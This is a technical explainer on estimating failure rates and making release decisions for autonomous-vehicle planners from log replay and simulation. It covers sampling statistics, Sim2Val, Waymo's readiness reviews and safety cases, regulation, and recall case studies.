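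Teams often run out of time before reviewing every flag. With 60 hours available, reviewers in the earlier example would finish 720 cases and leave 327. If they worked in random order, the unreviewed cases would include about 15 real failures. Treating those cases as passes would omit almost a third of the real failures among the flags. The team should report the unreviewed cases as unknown, or review a random sample of them to estimate how many are real failures. If it reviewed the most alarming cases first, it cannot assume that the rest contain failures at the same rate.

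The segments the automatic check never flagged contain another 2.5 real failures on average, spread over almost a million drives, so a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 0.25% chance of including one. To measure what the check misses, the developer has to run it on a separate collection of known failures. Topan and colleagues say that the safety argument must account for the measured precision and recall of such tools.

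## Estimating failure rates and deciding on a release

After triage, the developer has a count of confirmed failures. To decide on a release, the developer needs a failure rate, such as failures per hour of driving, and an estimate of how far it could be from the true rate.

With a uniform random sample, the average time between failures is the number of hours replayed divided by the number of failures. After correction for triage errors, the earlier example had about 50 real failures in a million ten-second segments. Those segments total 2,778 hours, so the planner failed about once every 56 hours. Given sampling error alone, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 75 hours.

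Topan and colleagues warn that a raw failure rate is not enough to argue that a vehicle is safe. Engineers also have to consider the rate's confidence interval, the accuracy of the tools that produced it, and whether the logs match the way customers will drive.

### The rule of three

A planner with no failures in the sample may still have a failure rate above zero. If failures happen independently at an average rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). This falls to 5% when rT is about 3. After T hours without a failure, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T.

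Under this "rule of three", NVIDIA's example target of one failure in 20,000 hours requires about 60,000 hours without a failure. The requirement rises to about 95,000 hours if one failure occurs and about 126,000 if two occur.

The test is hard to pass even for a good planner. One that fails once in 40,000 hours is twice as safe as the target, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 60,000 hours without a failure. A planner ten times as safe as the target has a 74% chance. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an inadequate planner will pass. A planner that only just misses the target passes about 5% of the time, so if a developer tests ten such candidates on fresh logs, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

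Fatal crashes require far more hours of testing. Topan and colleagues describe targets of one failure in 10 million to 100 million hours, which would take 30 million to 300 million failure-free hours to demonstrate.

When those hours are simulated, the rule of three limits only the simulated failure rate. Suppose the simulated drivers yield so readily that half of the planner's failures never appear. Then 60,000 clean hours limit the simulated rate to one failure in 20,000 hours, but the real rate could be as high as one in 10,000 without the developer knowing. Ten times as much simulation would tighten the limit on the simulated rate but would still miss half of the failures.

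### Reweighting a sample with extra hard segments

A developer that simulates a disproportionate number of hard segments has to correct for this before quoting an overall rate. The usual method is to divide the logs into groups, called strata, and weight each group's failure rate by its share of ordinary driving:

overall rate = Σ (share of driving × failures / segments simulated)

In this invented example, the developer simulates equal numbers of easy and hard segments.

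| | Easy segments | Hard segments |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary driving | 99% | 1% |
| Segments simulated | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 1 | 20 |
| Failures per million segments | 100 | 2,000 |
| Contribution to the overall rate | 99 per million | 20 per million |

The overall rate is 119 failures per million segments, or about one every 23 hours. Pooling the results without weights gives 21 failures in 20,000 segments, or 1,050 per million, which is almost nine times too high.

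The weighted estimate is fragile because a single easy failure contributes 99 of the 119 per million. Removing that failure would lower the estimate to 20 per million, and adding another like it would raise it to 218. A reviewer's verdict on one simulation could therefore change the published rate sixfold.

If the true rates are close to these estimates, the estimated overall rate has a standard error of about 99 per million. Nearly all of that error comes from the easy group, so simulating more hard segments would barely reduce it. Simulating 100,000 easy segments instead of 10,000 would reduce it to about 32 per million. Even a plain random sample of 20,000 segments would do better than the equal split between easy and hard segments, with an error of about 77 per million.

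The weights also have to match the planned service. If hard segments make up 3% of driving in a new city instead of 1%, the same planner's estimated rate rises from 119 to 157 per million. That assumes hard segments there are no harder than those in the logs.

### Comparing two releases on the same segments

Developers often need to know whether a new release is better than the last one, which takes less data than estimating either release's failure rate precisely. The most efficient method is a paired comparison, in which both releases drive the same segments. Suppose each drives the same 100,000 segments, with these results:

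| | New release passes | New release fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old release passes | 99,870 | 10 |
| Old release fails | 30 | 90 |

The old release failed 120 times and the new one 100 times. If the two had driven separate random samples, the difference of 20 would have a standard error of about 15, so it could easily be chance. In the paired test, the 90 segments that both releases failed cancel out. The comparison then depends only on the 40 segments that one release failed and the other passed, and the standard error falls to about 6. The old release failed 30 of these and the new one failed 10. Two equally good releases would produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.2% of the time. The developer would need 550,000 segments for each release to match this precision with separate samples.

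Pairing also cancels simulation artefacts that affect both releases equally, but not those that depend on how the planner drives, such as the extra rear-end collisions in log replay when the new release drives slightly slower. The comparison needs segments held out from development.

Simulations can also give different results when nothing has changed. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* reports about ten repeated evaluations of the same software. In 95% of comparisons, the collision score for a group of scenarios changed by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group. For 100,000 segments, 1.5% would be 1,500, far more than the 40 differences in the example. A developer should therefore run the old release twice and count how many segments change from pass to fail between the two runs.

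Even if the improvement is real, the new release has ten failures that the old one did not. The 30 failures it fixed might all be scraped kerbs, while the ten new ones might include a collision with a cyclist. Engineers need to review every new failure and compare severity as well as totals.

### When risk moves from one group to another

A release can reduce total crashes while making the roads more dangerous for some people. Suppose the old release has 80 simulated injury collisions with vehicles and 20 with pedestrians or cyclists. Over the same distance, the new release has 50 with vehicles and 30 with pedestrians or cyclists. The total falls by 20%, but the risk to pedestrians and cyclists rises by 50%.

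An automated vehicle can reduce overall risk while increasing it for some road users. Topan and colleagues call this "risk transfer" and want developers to show that it has not happened. They cite an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, in which a vehicle is safer than human drivers overall, but most of its crashes involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. Such a vehicle might be unacceptable despite its good average. A developer that separated its results into vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians would still miss the problem unless someone noticed what the injured pedestrians were wearing.

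Waymo's collision avoidance tests address part of this problem by setting a separate standard for each group. Waymo's system must do at least as well as NIEON, the model of an attentive driver, in every category of conflict, across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo gives the model a faster response time in tests with pedestrians and cyclists, so the system must meet a higher standard where injuries are more likely.

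Comparing releases by category is unreliable when the categories are small. If one release has three failures in a category and the next has six, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. A rule that blocks a release after any increase would therefore stop many harmless releases, but one that requires statistical proof of an increase would allow many dangerous ones. Reviewers can often learn more by reading the individual failures than by counting them.

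### Sim2Val: combining simulated and real driving

None of these calculations corrects for differences between the simulator and real driving. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a small amount of real driving to correct the results of a large amount of simulation. The method, from a team at NVIDIA, Harvard and Stanford, adapts a standard statistical technique called control variates.

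The developer first collects n real drives and simulates each of them. For drive i, Fᵢ is the real measurement, such as the closest distance to another vehicle, and Gᵢ is the simulated one. The developer then simulates k more drives that have no matching real measurement, with results G′ⱼ. The estimate of the real average is:

estimate = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

The factor β sets how strongly the simulations adjust the real average. Suppose the closest distance averages 10.5 metres in 100 real drives and 11 metres in simulations of the same drives. In 1,000 further simulations, it averages 10 metres. The 100 real drives were probably a little easier than usual, so the method lowers their average. With β = 0.9, the estimate is 10.5 − 0.9 × (11 − 10), or 9.6 metres. If the simulator always adds half a metre to the distance, this error appears in both simulated averages and cancels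 out.

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated results. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = (Var(F)/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

The simulations don't improve the estimate if the correlation is zero, but if it is close to 1 and k is much larger than n, a few real drives combined with simulations can give an estimate as precise as one from many real drives alone.

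Luo and colleagues tested this on real driving at intersections, with 138 paired drives and 781 additional simulations. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation was 0.995 and the variance fell by 82.9%. Matching that precision with real driving alone would have taken 807 drives. On curved roads, the variance of the same measure fell by 69.5%.

The method reduced variance much less where the correlation was weaker. In nuPlan, the researchers used open-loop results, which take little compute, to estimate closed-loop performance at intersections. The variance fell by up to 22%, or 35% after they trained a small neural network to predict the closed-loop result from the open-loop scores and features of the scene. In an experiment with a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the variance fell by just 0.3%.

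Adding a trained predictor increased the variance reduction for the robot to 6%. Luo and colleagues say matching this without simulation would take 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the real tests used to train the predictor. A 6% reduction is equivalent to only about 6% more real tests, because variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests.

Sim2Val has two limits that matter for a release decision. It assumes that the real and simulated drives are random samples of the driving that the developer wants to measure, so a set with extra hard segments needs reweighting. It also needs pairs of real and simulated drives by the planner under test. In the intersection experiment, the same driving policy produced both. A candidate that has never driven on the road has no such pairs, so the developer must either collect some with a safety driver or assume that the correlation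 between real and simulated results for an earlier planner still applies.

Sim2Val provides good evidence about everyday driving but much weaker evidence about fatal crashes. It estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture rare dangers. Every drive has a closest distance to another vehicle, but hardly any has a crash. If none of the 138 real drives contains a collision, the simulator has no variation to predict, and the developer learns no more about the real crash rate than the rule of three allows.

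### Waymo's readiness reviews

Waymo has published the most detailed account of how replay results enter a release decision. In 2020, Waymo said it required a readiness review for every new software version, major hardware change and significant expansion of the operational design domain, and for removing the safety driver. It sets its performance criteria before the review and delays the change if the system isn't ready.

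These reviews use both simulated deployment methods described earlier, full log replay and simulation after takeovers, to estimate how often the system would crash, fail to complete a trip or break a traffic rule. Waymo compares the predicted crash rates with those of human drivers under similar conditions and gives the most weight to severe crashes.

Waymo built the scenarios for its 2022 collision avoidance tests mostly from sensor data it had recorded on a test track. It limits the number of scenarios in which NIEON always or never avoids a collision, because they don't help distinguish good driving from bad.

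Waymo does not require its system to beat NIEON in every scenario. This is reasonable because NIEON, a simulated driver, gets credit for the best result from braking, swerving left or swerving right, whereas a real driver has to choose one in advance. However, a group of scenarios can pass even if Waymo's system crashes in some where NIEON avoided a crash.

The scenarios also aren't weighted by how often they occur on the road, so the tests cannot produce a crash rate as log replay can, which is the main reason to use both methods. Logs also help Waymo decide which emergencies to test. Before starting driverless service in San Francisco, Waymo found that its vehicles were 50 times more likely to meet more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds there than in suburban Phoenix, so engineers added scenarios in which someone suddenly steps out of a crowd.

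### Twelve criteria for approval

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo now uses to approve a release. The table summarises what the company assesses under each.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and the harm that could follow |
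| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to other people's mistakes, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity |
| Impeded progress | Unnecessary stops, slow driving and stranded vehicles |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and in real or simulated driving |
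| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Coverage of situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Known bugs, rated by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", and whether teams resolve them on time |
| Field safety | The ability to detect new dangers after release and suspend the service |

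Replay matters most for predicting collision risk. Waymo predicts a collision rate by combining real collisions with counterfactually simulated ones from testing and past operations, then compares that rate with a human benchmark. It also checks for regressions against earlier releases and tries to match changes in the rate to specific engineering work, which is valuable because an unexplained improvement may have come from a change in the simulator.

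Some of the data comes from earlier releases that Waymo still considers relevant. Including it gives the company far more miles, but the more the planner has changed since then, the less useful those miles are for evaluating it. Favarò and colleagues recognise that some data sources justify more confidence than others.

The specialist responsible for each method writes a report on the candidate. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and recommends whether to release the candidate, and a Safety Board of executives decides. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to relax a standard after a disappointing result.

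The board decides how to release the software as well as whether to release it. It can exclude driving in dense fog, release the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage or assign more of that mileage to familiar cities. If the evidence supports a rate below one serious failure per million miles, limiting the first stage to 50,000 miles keeps the expected number of serious failures below 0.05. But a stage that short is unlikely to reveal a rare defect, so completing it without incident adds little confidence that severe crashes are rare.

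### How much should judgement decide?

Waymo does not use a formula to combine its twelve results. Favarò and colleagues say that no criterion formally outranks the others and that one failing measure rarely settles the decision, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a stricter order. A system that breaks a fixed requirement in any test fails, and the evaluation ends. Only systems that meet all the fixed requirements go on to a broader assessment of how likely and how severe their failures are. A system that takes a forbidden action therefore can't pass on good average results. But a single undetected simulation artefact could cause a good planner to fail, so each apparent violation would need careful review before the planner is rejected.

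Waymo's approach lets experts discount simulations they doubt, but they could also use that discretion to dismiss inconvenient results. Outsiders cannot tell which has happened, because Waymo does not publish its numerical targets in the 2025 paper. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure.

Other developers also rely partly on judgement. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, found that developers decide when to move on from a testing phase by combining safety measures, legal requirements, benchmarks and engineering experience. Two participants also described waiting until the vehicle behaved consistently over enough miles, and one of them stressed how hard it is to know how many are enough.

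For a release decision, replay is best at comparing a candidate with earlier releases over many varied, ordinary drives. Track tests check whether the simulated car brakes and steers like the real one. Supervised road driving exposes the candidate to real people who respond to it. Engineers have to judge what to do when these sources disagree. If a candidate looks safer in replay but its safety drivers take over more often to prevent collisions, the road result is a good reason to delay the release and look for a fault in the simulation.

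### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the argument for a release in writing. It breaks the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable into smaller claims and links each one to evidence. For a planner that changes lanes in city traffic, part of it might look like this:

- **Claim:** the planner forces another driver to brake hard less than once in 1,000 hours.
- **Evidence:** the planner did not do so in 3,000 hours of randomly selected logs, replayed with reactive agents.
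- **Assumptions:** the agents brake like real drivers, the logs match the planned service, and the automatic checks and reviewers miss few failures.
- **Support for the assumptions:** the developer has compared the agents with recorded drivers, checked the mix of roads and planted known failures among the cases for review.

As the example shows, observing no failures in 3,000 hours is not enough by itself, because it may not support the claim if any of the assumptions is wrong.

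*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's approach. According to the 2025 paper, safety experts who do not run the tests write the company's safety case, which reduces the risk that a team will defend its own method. Another internal reviewer checks for bias. These people all work for Waymo, so this is weaker than an outside review with access to the data.

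Outside reviews can also cover less than they appear to. NVIDIA reports that the testing company TÜV Rheinland assessed the safety planning for NVIDIA's driverless system against three international standards. Such an assessment can show that a developer plans to collect the right evidence, but not that the finished system is safe.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for a release. Two developers could therefore hold the same replay result to very different standards in their safety cases.

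### What regulators ask of simulation

In June 2026, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. Their virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria", and the driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) adds that manufacturers must provide structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, which is the purpose of a safety case.

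WAM said in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but an AI-generated summary accompanying The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives the date as January 2027.

Topan and colleagues explain how a developer might meet the credibility requirement. They use the new UN regulation, and an existing one on driver assistance, to organise the evidence into five areas:

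- **Scope:** what the developer will use the simulator for, and its known limits.
- **Management:** where the data came from, which software versions produced each result, and whether the staff are qualified.
- **Verification:** whether the code is correct and numerical errors stay within known bounds.
- **Validation:** how well the results agree with real driving, and how uncertain they are.
- **Suitability:** whether all this evidence justifies using the simulator for the particular claim.

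The European Union already had a regulation for automated vehicles, 2022/1426, which includes a credibility assessment for virtual testing. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that this regulation and the earlier UN rules on automated lane keeping both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. The EU regulation ties its acceptance criteria to the system's operational design domain, while the lane-keeping rules do not. The EU approach suits replay better, since a failure rate from one city's logs means little without a benchmark for similar roads.

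The United States supports the new UN regulation, according to WAM, but it relies on manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve each model before sale. In 2018, NHTSA published a research report on testing automated vehicles within their operational design domains. Waymo wrote in 2020 that the report illustrates the important role of simulation, but that NHTSA had not yet proposed new safety standards for automated driving. The report can guide developers' testing, but it does not require them to prove that their simulators are accurate.

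States add their own requirements. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) describes a tiered permit system in California, state authorisation for driverless vehicles in Texas, and self-certification with detailed guidelines in Pennsylvania. California also requires experience on its roads before it grants a deployment permit, so a developer cannot qualify there through simulation alone.

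## What replay results can and cannot show

Suppose a candidate planner drives a million replayed segments without a serious failure. To conclude that it is safe enough for the road, a developer has to accept four premises:

1. The log contains the facts that would have decided the outcome.
2. The simulator responds to the candidate as the real world would.
3. The logged situations are the ones that the candidate would meet.
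4. The automatic checks and the reviewers catch the failures that matter.

The conclusion needs all four, and running more segments cannot make up for a false one.

### One recording, two possible drivers

The computer scientist Judea Pearl breaks a counterfactual question into three steps. The analyst infers the hidden conditions from what happened, changes one action while keeping those conditions fixed, and predicts the outcome. In a replay, the changed action is the ego vehicle's driving, and the hidden conditions include how alert the other drivers were and how much grip the road had.

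In the delivery-van example, the driver in the left lane had a clear road and held 15 metres per second. Both an attentive driver and one reading a message would have done that, but they would have reacted very differently to the candidate, which pulls out 18 metres ahead at 9 metres per second.

| | Attentive driver | Distracted driver |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in the recording | Holds 15 m/s | Holds 15 m/s |
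| Reaction to the cut-in | After 1.5 s | After 2.8 s |
| Gap left at that moment | 9 m | 1.2 m |
| Braking needed to avoid contact | 2 m/s² | 15 m/s² |
| Outcome | No collision | Collision at a closing speed of about 4 m/s, even with braking at 8 m/s² |

Suppose one driver in ten is distracted. An attentive driver and a distracted one would both have produced this recording, so it doesn't change the probability that this driver was distracted, and the cut-in has a 10% chance of ending in a collision.

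Another recording might give more evidence about whether the driver was distracted. Suppose a car further ahead braked at second two and the driver promptly slowed down. If 95% of attentive drivers and 20% of distracted ones would have slowed down promptly, the probability that this driver was distracted falls from 10% to about 2%. But a driver who was alert at second two may be looking at a phone by second four.

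The road's grip can be just as uncertain. An expert who stops from 15 metres per second over 50 metres needs to brake at only 2.25 metres per second squared, which is possible on a dry road and on one covered in wet leaves. A candidate planner that starts braking 22 metres before the line needs 5.1 metres per second squared. If the leaves allow only 4, the car will slide past the line, and the recording of the expert's gentle stop would not have revealed that limit.

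Log replay reproduces the other drivers' recorded actions without modeling the reasons for them. Reactive agents have a different weakness, because they may not behave like the particular drivers in the recording. Zanardi and colleagues formally define a counterfactual by its road users, a driving policy for each of them, a model of vehicle motion, the recorded starting state and a time limit. A developer may fit the policies to the particular recording, but the definition does not require it. Without that fitting, the simulation omits Pearl's first step and estimates what would happen to a typical driver starting from the same position, which may differ from what would have happened to the recorded driver.

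For a release decision, the developer needs to know how often the candidate would crash across all the drivers it meets. Averaging over attentive and distracted drivers, as Nuro does with its range of reaction times, works well for this if the mix of drivers is right. Zanardi and colleagues suggest basing the mix on insurance claims and on the misbehaviour that automated vehicles already record. Averaging is less useful for a single event, such as a takeover, where the developer wants to know whether one real car would have crashed.

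### When the replacement driver takes over

In Pearl's second step, the analyst also has to choose how early to change the driving. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, according to Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Waymo added that, according to its model, a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

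Like the NIEON tests, that comparison leaves out the speed chosen before the emergency. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a small difference could have mattered. If the car had braked equally hard from the same point at a little under 16 mph, it would have stopped before reaching the child. Waymo may be right about reactions, but that doesn't settle whether a careful driver passing a school at drop-off time would have hit her. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools, including whether they keep to speed limits.

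### Does the simulator respond as the road would?

Topan and colleagues recommend repeating NVIDIA's log-to-sim consistency check throughout a project, because both the simulator and the driving software keep changing. They also track the differences between log and simulation separately for each safety claim. Separate tracking is useful because a simulator that brakes the car too sharply affects a claim about emergency stops more than one about lane choice.

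The check is good at exposing errors in vehicle motion, timing and sensor data, but it reveals much less about how other road users would respond to a different planner. When the ego vehicle repeats its own drive, every other car is in the right place, so plain log replay could pass the check perfectly even though it produces false rear-end collisions when other planners are tested.

Sim2Val's experiment on real driving has the same limitation. Luo and colleagues replayed two seconds of each recorded event and then simulated eight seconds in closed loop, using the same policy that had driven the real car. The simulated and real distances to other vehicles matched closely. This is strong evidence that the simulator can reproduce that policy's driving, but a candidate that merges earlier or follows more closely would rely on parts of the simulator that the experiment barely tested.

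*RealEngine* (2025) replaced real camera and lidar data with simulated data and found that planners' scores differed by only about 1%. The experiment was open-loop, so it shows mainly that the rendering works near the recorded path, although the paper presents it as support for closed-loop testing. Large errors in a few dangerous scenes can also change an overall score by only 1%.

Comparisons with real vehicles have found that simulation can make a driving system look better or worse than it is. *Cam2Sim* (2026) tested one driving system on a real road and in two versions of a simulation. The system never completed the scenario when it was given images from CARLA, an open-source simulator with artificial towns. It completed every run and stayed closer to its real-road path when the images were reconstructed from real camera data. A developer who had used only CARLA's images would have seen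 a failure caused by the simulator.

*Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) reports the opposite error. The researchers tested openpilot first in software alone and then with a real car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The stopping tests had much more dangerous outcomes with the real car, and the researchers say software simulation alone would not have revealed the problem. The simulated vehicle also responded more sharply to control commands than the real one.

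The software can change between the data centre and the car. One engineer interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* said that a neural network may behave differently once a team has converted and optimised it for the car's smaller computer. Developers can reduce this risk by replaying logs through the version that will run in the car, on the hardware the car uses.

### How well simulated scores predict driving

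In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) measured how well open-loop errors predict closed-loop driving. They tested 82 models on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres and compared each model's errors on recorded data with its closed-loop driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for violations.

Earlier research had recommended two error measures, but their correlations with the driving score were only 0.22 and 0.56. NAVSIM's score also predicted closed-loop results less well in CARLA than it had in nuPlan. Aich and colleagues suggest that the score's assumptions about other road users are the cause.

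The researchers' own measure gives more weight to errors in scenes where the model is uncertain. They estimate this uncertainty by running each scene through the model several times, with different parts switched off at random, and checking how much the answers vary. The measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, and 0.80 when they estimated uncertainty from several models instead.

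With a correlation of 0.69, the measure accounts for about 48% of the variation in driving scores. Many of the 82 models were the same design saved at different stages of training or run with parts switched off, so they probably differed in quality more than two releases close to approval would. Like other open-loop scores, the measure is therefore more suitable for screening than for comparing such releases.

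Aich and colleagues also tested small robot vehicles in the real world. In short tests with traffic lights and mechanical toys crossing the path, an uncertainty-weighted error correlated best with every measure of driving. On longer outdoor routes, a plain average error predicted the driving score better. They leave tests with full-sized cars to future work.

A developer of autonomous vehicles could test replay directly by forecasting a new planner's behaviour from an older planner's logs, publishing the forecast, and then comparing it with the new planner's record on the road. None appears to have published such a test.

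OpenAI applied the same approach to language models in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), replaying recorded conversations through unreleased models and registering forecasts for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking before its release. Across several releases, some forecast only in retrospect, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but the largest errors were roughly ten times greater. The method could not measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

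A developer could first test the simulator on events that happen often enough to count, such as hard braking or unnecessary stops. Accurate rates for these events would not prove that the simulator predicts crashes, but a large error would be a good reason to distrust its estimated crash rate.

### Situations that the expert never entered

Statisticians call the range of situations a dataset covers its support. An expert that always stays two seconds behind the car ahead leaves no recordings of driving half a second behind it. If a candidate follows that closely, the simulator has to estimate how other drivers would respond without relevant examples. Learned traffic agents may also be least reliable in this situation, because they may have learned from the same cautious drives.

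A candidate can also make a mistake that only becomes dangerous much later. Suppose it fails to move into the left-turn lane and, 40 seconds later, forces its way across two lanes of traffic to make the turn. If the developer cuts the drive into ten-second segments, each segment starts with the ego vehicle where the expert was. The expert changed lanes in time, so the later segments start with the candidate already in the correct lane, and the replay never shows it forcing its way across.

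Simple imitation shows how large this effect can be. Bronstein and colleagues note that the worst-case error of a planner that only copies an expert's actions grows with the square of the driving time. Suppose such a planner has a one in 10,000 chance each second of making a mistake from which it never recovers. Over T seconds, the expected time it spends driving badly is:

expected bad driving ≈ 0.0001 × T² / 2

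For a five-minute drive, the expected total is 4.5 seconds. If the developer cuts the same drive into 30 ten-second segments, the expected total falls to 0.15 seconds, a thirtieth as much, because every segment starts from a good position. Most planners can recover from some mistakes, so the gap is usually smaller.

A Waymo recall shows how a vehicle can get into a situation that an expert would have avoided. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. In May, seven more drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. An expert that obeyed the signs would have left no recordings from inside the closed zones. Replay could easily leave out this kind of driving, although the recall report does not mention simulation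 and so is not evidence that Waymo's replays missed the fault.

Recorded logs work well for testing small changes to the planner that produced them, but much less well for testing a redesigned planner. Developers can reasonably argue that most candidates are small changes, so they will meet mostly the same situations as the old planner, and that each new release's drives will extend the logs for the next one. Simulating whole trips would expose more of a candidate's early mistakes, but would also increase pose divergence. Starting the candidate from slightly wrong positions, as pseudo-simulation does, covers small errors but not a wrong choice made a minute earlier.

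The developer can at least check whether the candidate gets into situations that the logs rarely cover. If the candidate spends 5% of its time less than one second behind another car and the expert spent 0.01%, the logs contain little evidence about how safely the candidate drives at that distance. The developer can then collect road data with a safety driver or restrict the planner to longer gaps.

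Road tests can reveal problems that simulation misses. In *Scaling Planning for Automated Driving using Simplistic Synthetic Data* (2023), a planner that worked in simulation failed in real-world tests until the researchers added vehicles in a nearby car park and a wider range of vehicle sizes to its training and test scenarios. The planner also seemed to work in simulation with an input grid four times coarser, but the finer grid gave a more comfortable ride on the road. The researchers concluded that even a simple simulator can be good enough if the team regularly compares it with real driving and extends it. Topan and colleagues similarly recommend using customers' drives after release to check the assumed mix of driving and the predicted failure rates.

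### What the checks look for

A collision check cannot flag a dangerous drive that ends without a collision. In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. A simulator that treated the water as ordinary road would show a smooth drive, which the collision check would pass. The developer needs both a model of the water and a rule requiring the car to stop.

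Checks can also penalise driving that went well. *Dash2Sim* (2026) notes that the recorded drives in a hard set of nuPlan scenarios score only 85 when replayed. No candidate planner was in control, so the missing points must come from the original driving, the data or the scoring rules. The paper therefore treats a high score as evidence that a log is usable, but does not treat a lower score as proof that the log is faulty.

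Replay lets developers easily apply a new check to old simulations. After a car first encounters a flooded road, for example, engineers could search every stored run for cars that drove into deep water, provided the simulator represents it. But they can't add a check for a danger until someone has recognised it.

### Why a failure counts for more than a clean run

Suppose a candidate would really fail in one segment out of 10,000. The simulator reproduces 60% of those failures and shows a false failure in 0.5% of the other segments. A single result then changes the probability of a real failure as follows:

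| Simulated result | Probability of a real failure | Change from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1.2% | About 120 times higher |
| No failure | 0.004% | About 2.5 times lower |

Almost 99% of the flagged failures are still false, but each one gives engineers something specific to investigate, which a clean run does not.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found a similar pattern in a small test-track experiment. It used simulation to design tests for a car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. In eight track runs of two tests that had failed in simulation, the car broke the safety condition five times, including one collision. In that run, the car braked but then kept inching forward while the test pedestrian hesitated, and hit it.

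Simulation was useful for finding real failures, but with only eight runs, the true share of predicted failures that would occur on the track could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths. Of the runs predicted to be safe, 93.3% were safe on the track, but a failure in one of every 15 runs would be far too many for a car in public service. A run correctly predicted to be safe could still be a near miss. In one test, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. The shortest distance also varied widely between runs, from 3 to 14 metres in another test.

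Clean runs become better evidence if the developer measures how often the simulator reproduces known road failures. In the example above, if the simulator reproduced 95% of them instead of 60%, a clean run would lower the probability of a real failure by a factor of about 20 instead of 2.5. The measurement applies only to the kinds of failure in the validation set. A simulator that reliably reproduces late braking may still miss poor lane choices.

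An overall agreement rate can hide this weakness. *SimFusion* reports an informative rate because its scenarios were balanced between passes and failures, but the same measure would be misleading for ordinary driving. If 10 out of 10,000 real drives fail and a simulator passes all 10,000, its results match the road results 99.9% of the time but miss every failure. Developers who compare simulation with road results should therefore report the share of real failures that the simulator reproduced.

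### Failures that reached the road

Waymo's school-bus recall is the best-documented case of a new release causing an old feature to malfunction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software already had features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software could then wrongly treat a car that was yielding to a school bus as blocking it, and drive the car on before the bus had turned off its red lights or retracted its stop arm.

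Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October. "Following successful validation", Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and later recalled the software used in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

The recall report does not state which tests the August release had passed, so it does not show that simulation missed the fault. Replaying the old and new releases through the same school-bus stops could, in principle, have revealed the change, but only if the test checked whether the car obeyed the traffic rule and the segments were long enough to include the whole wait. A ten-second segment might end while the car was still stopped.

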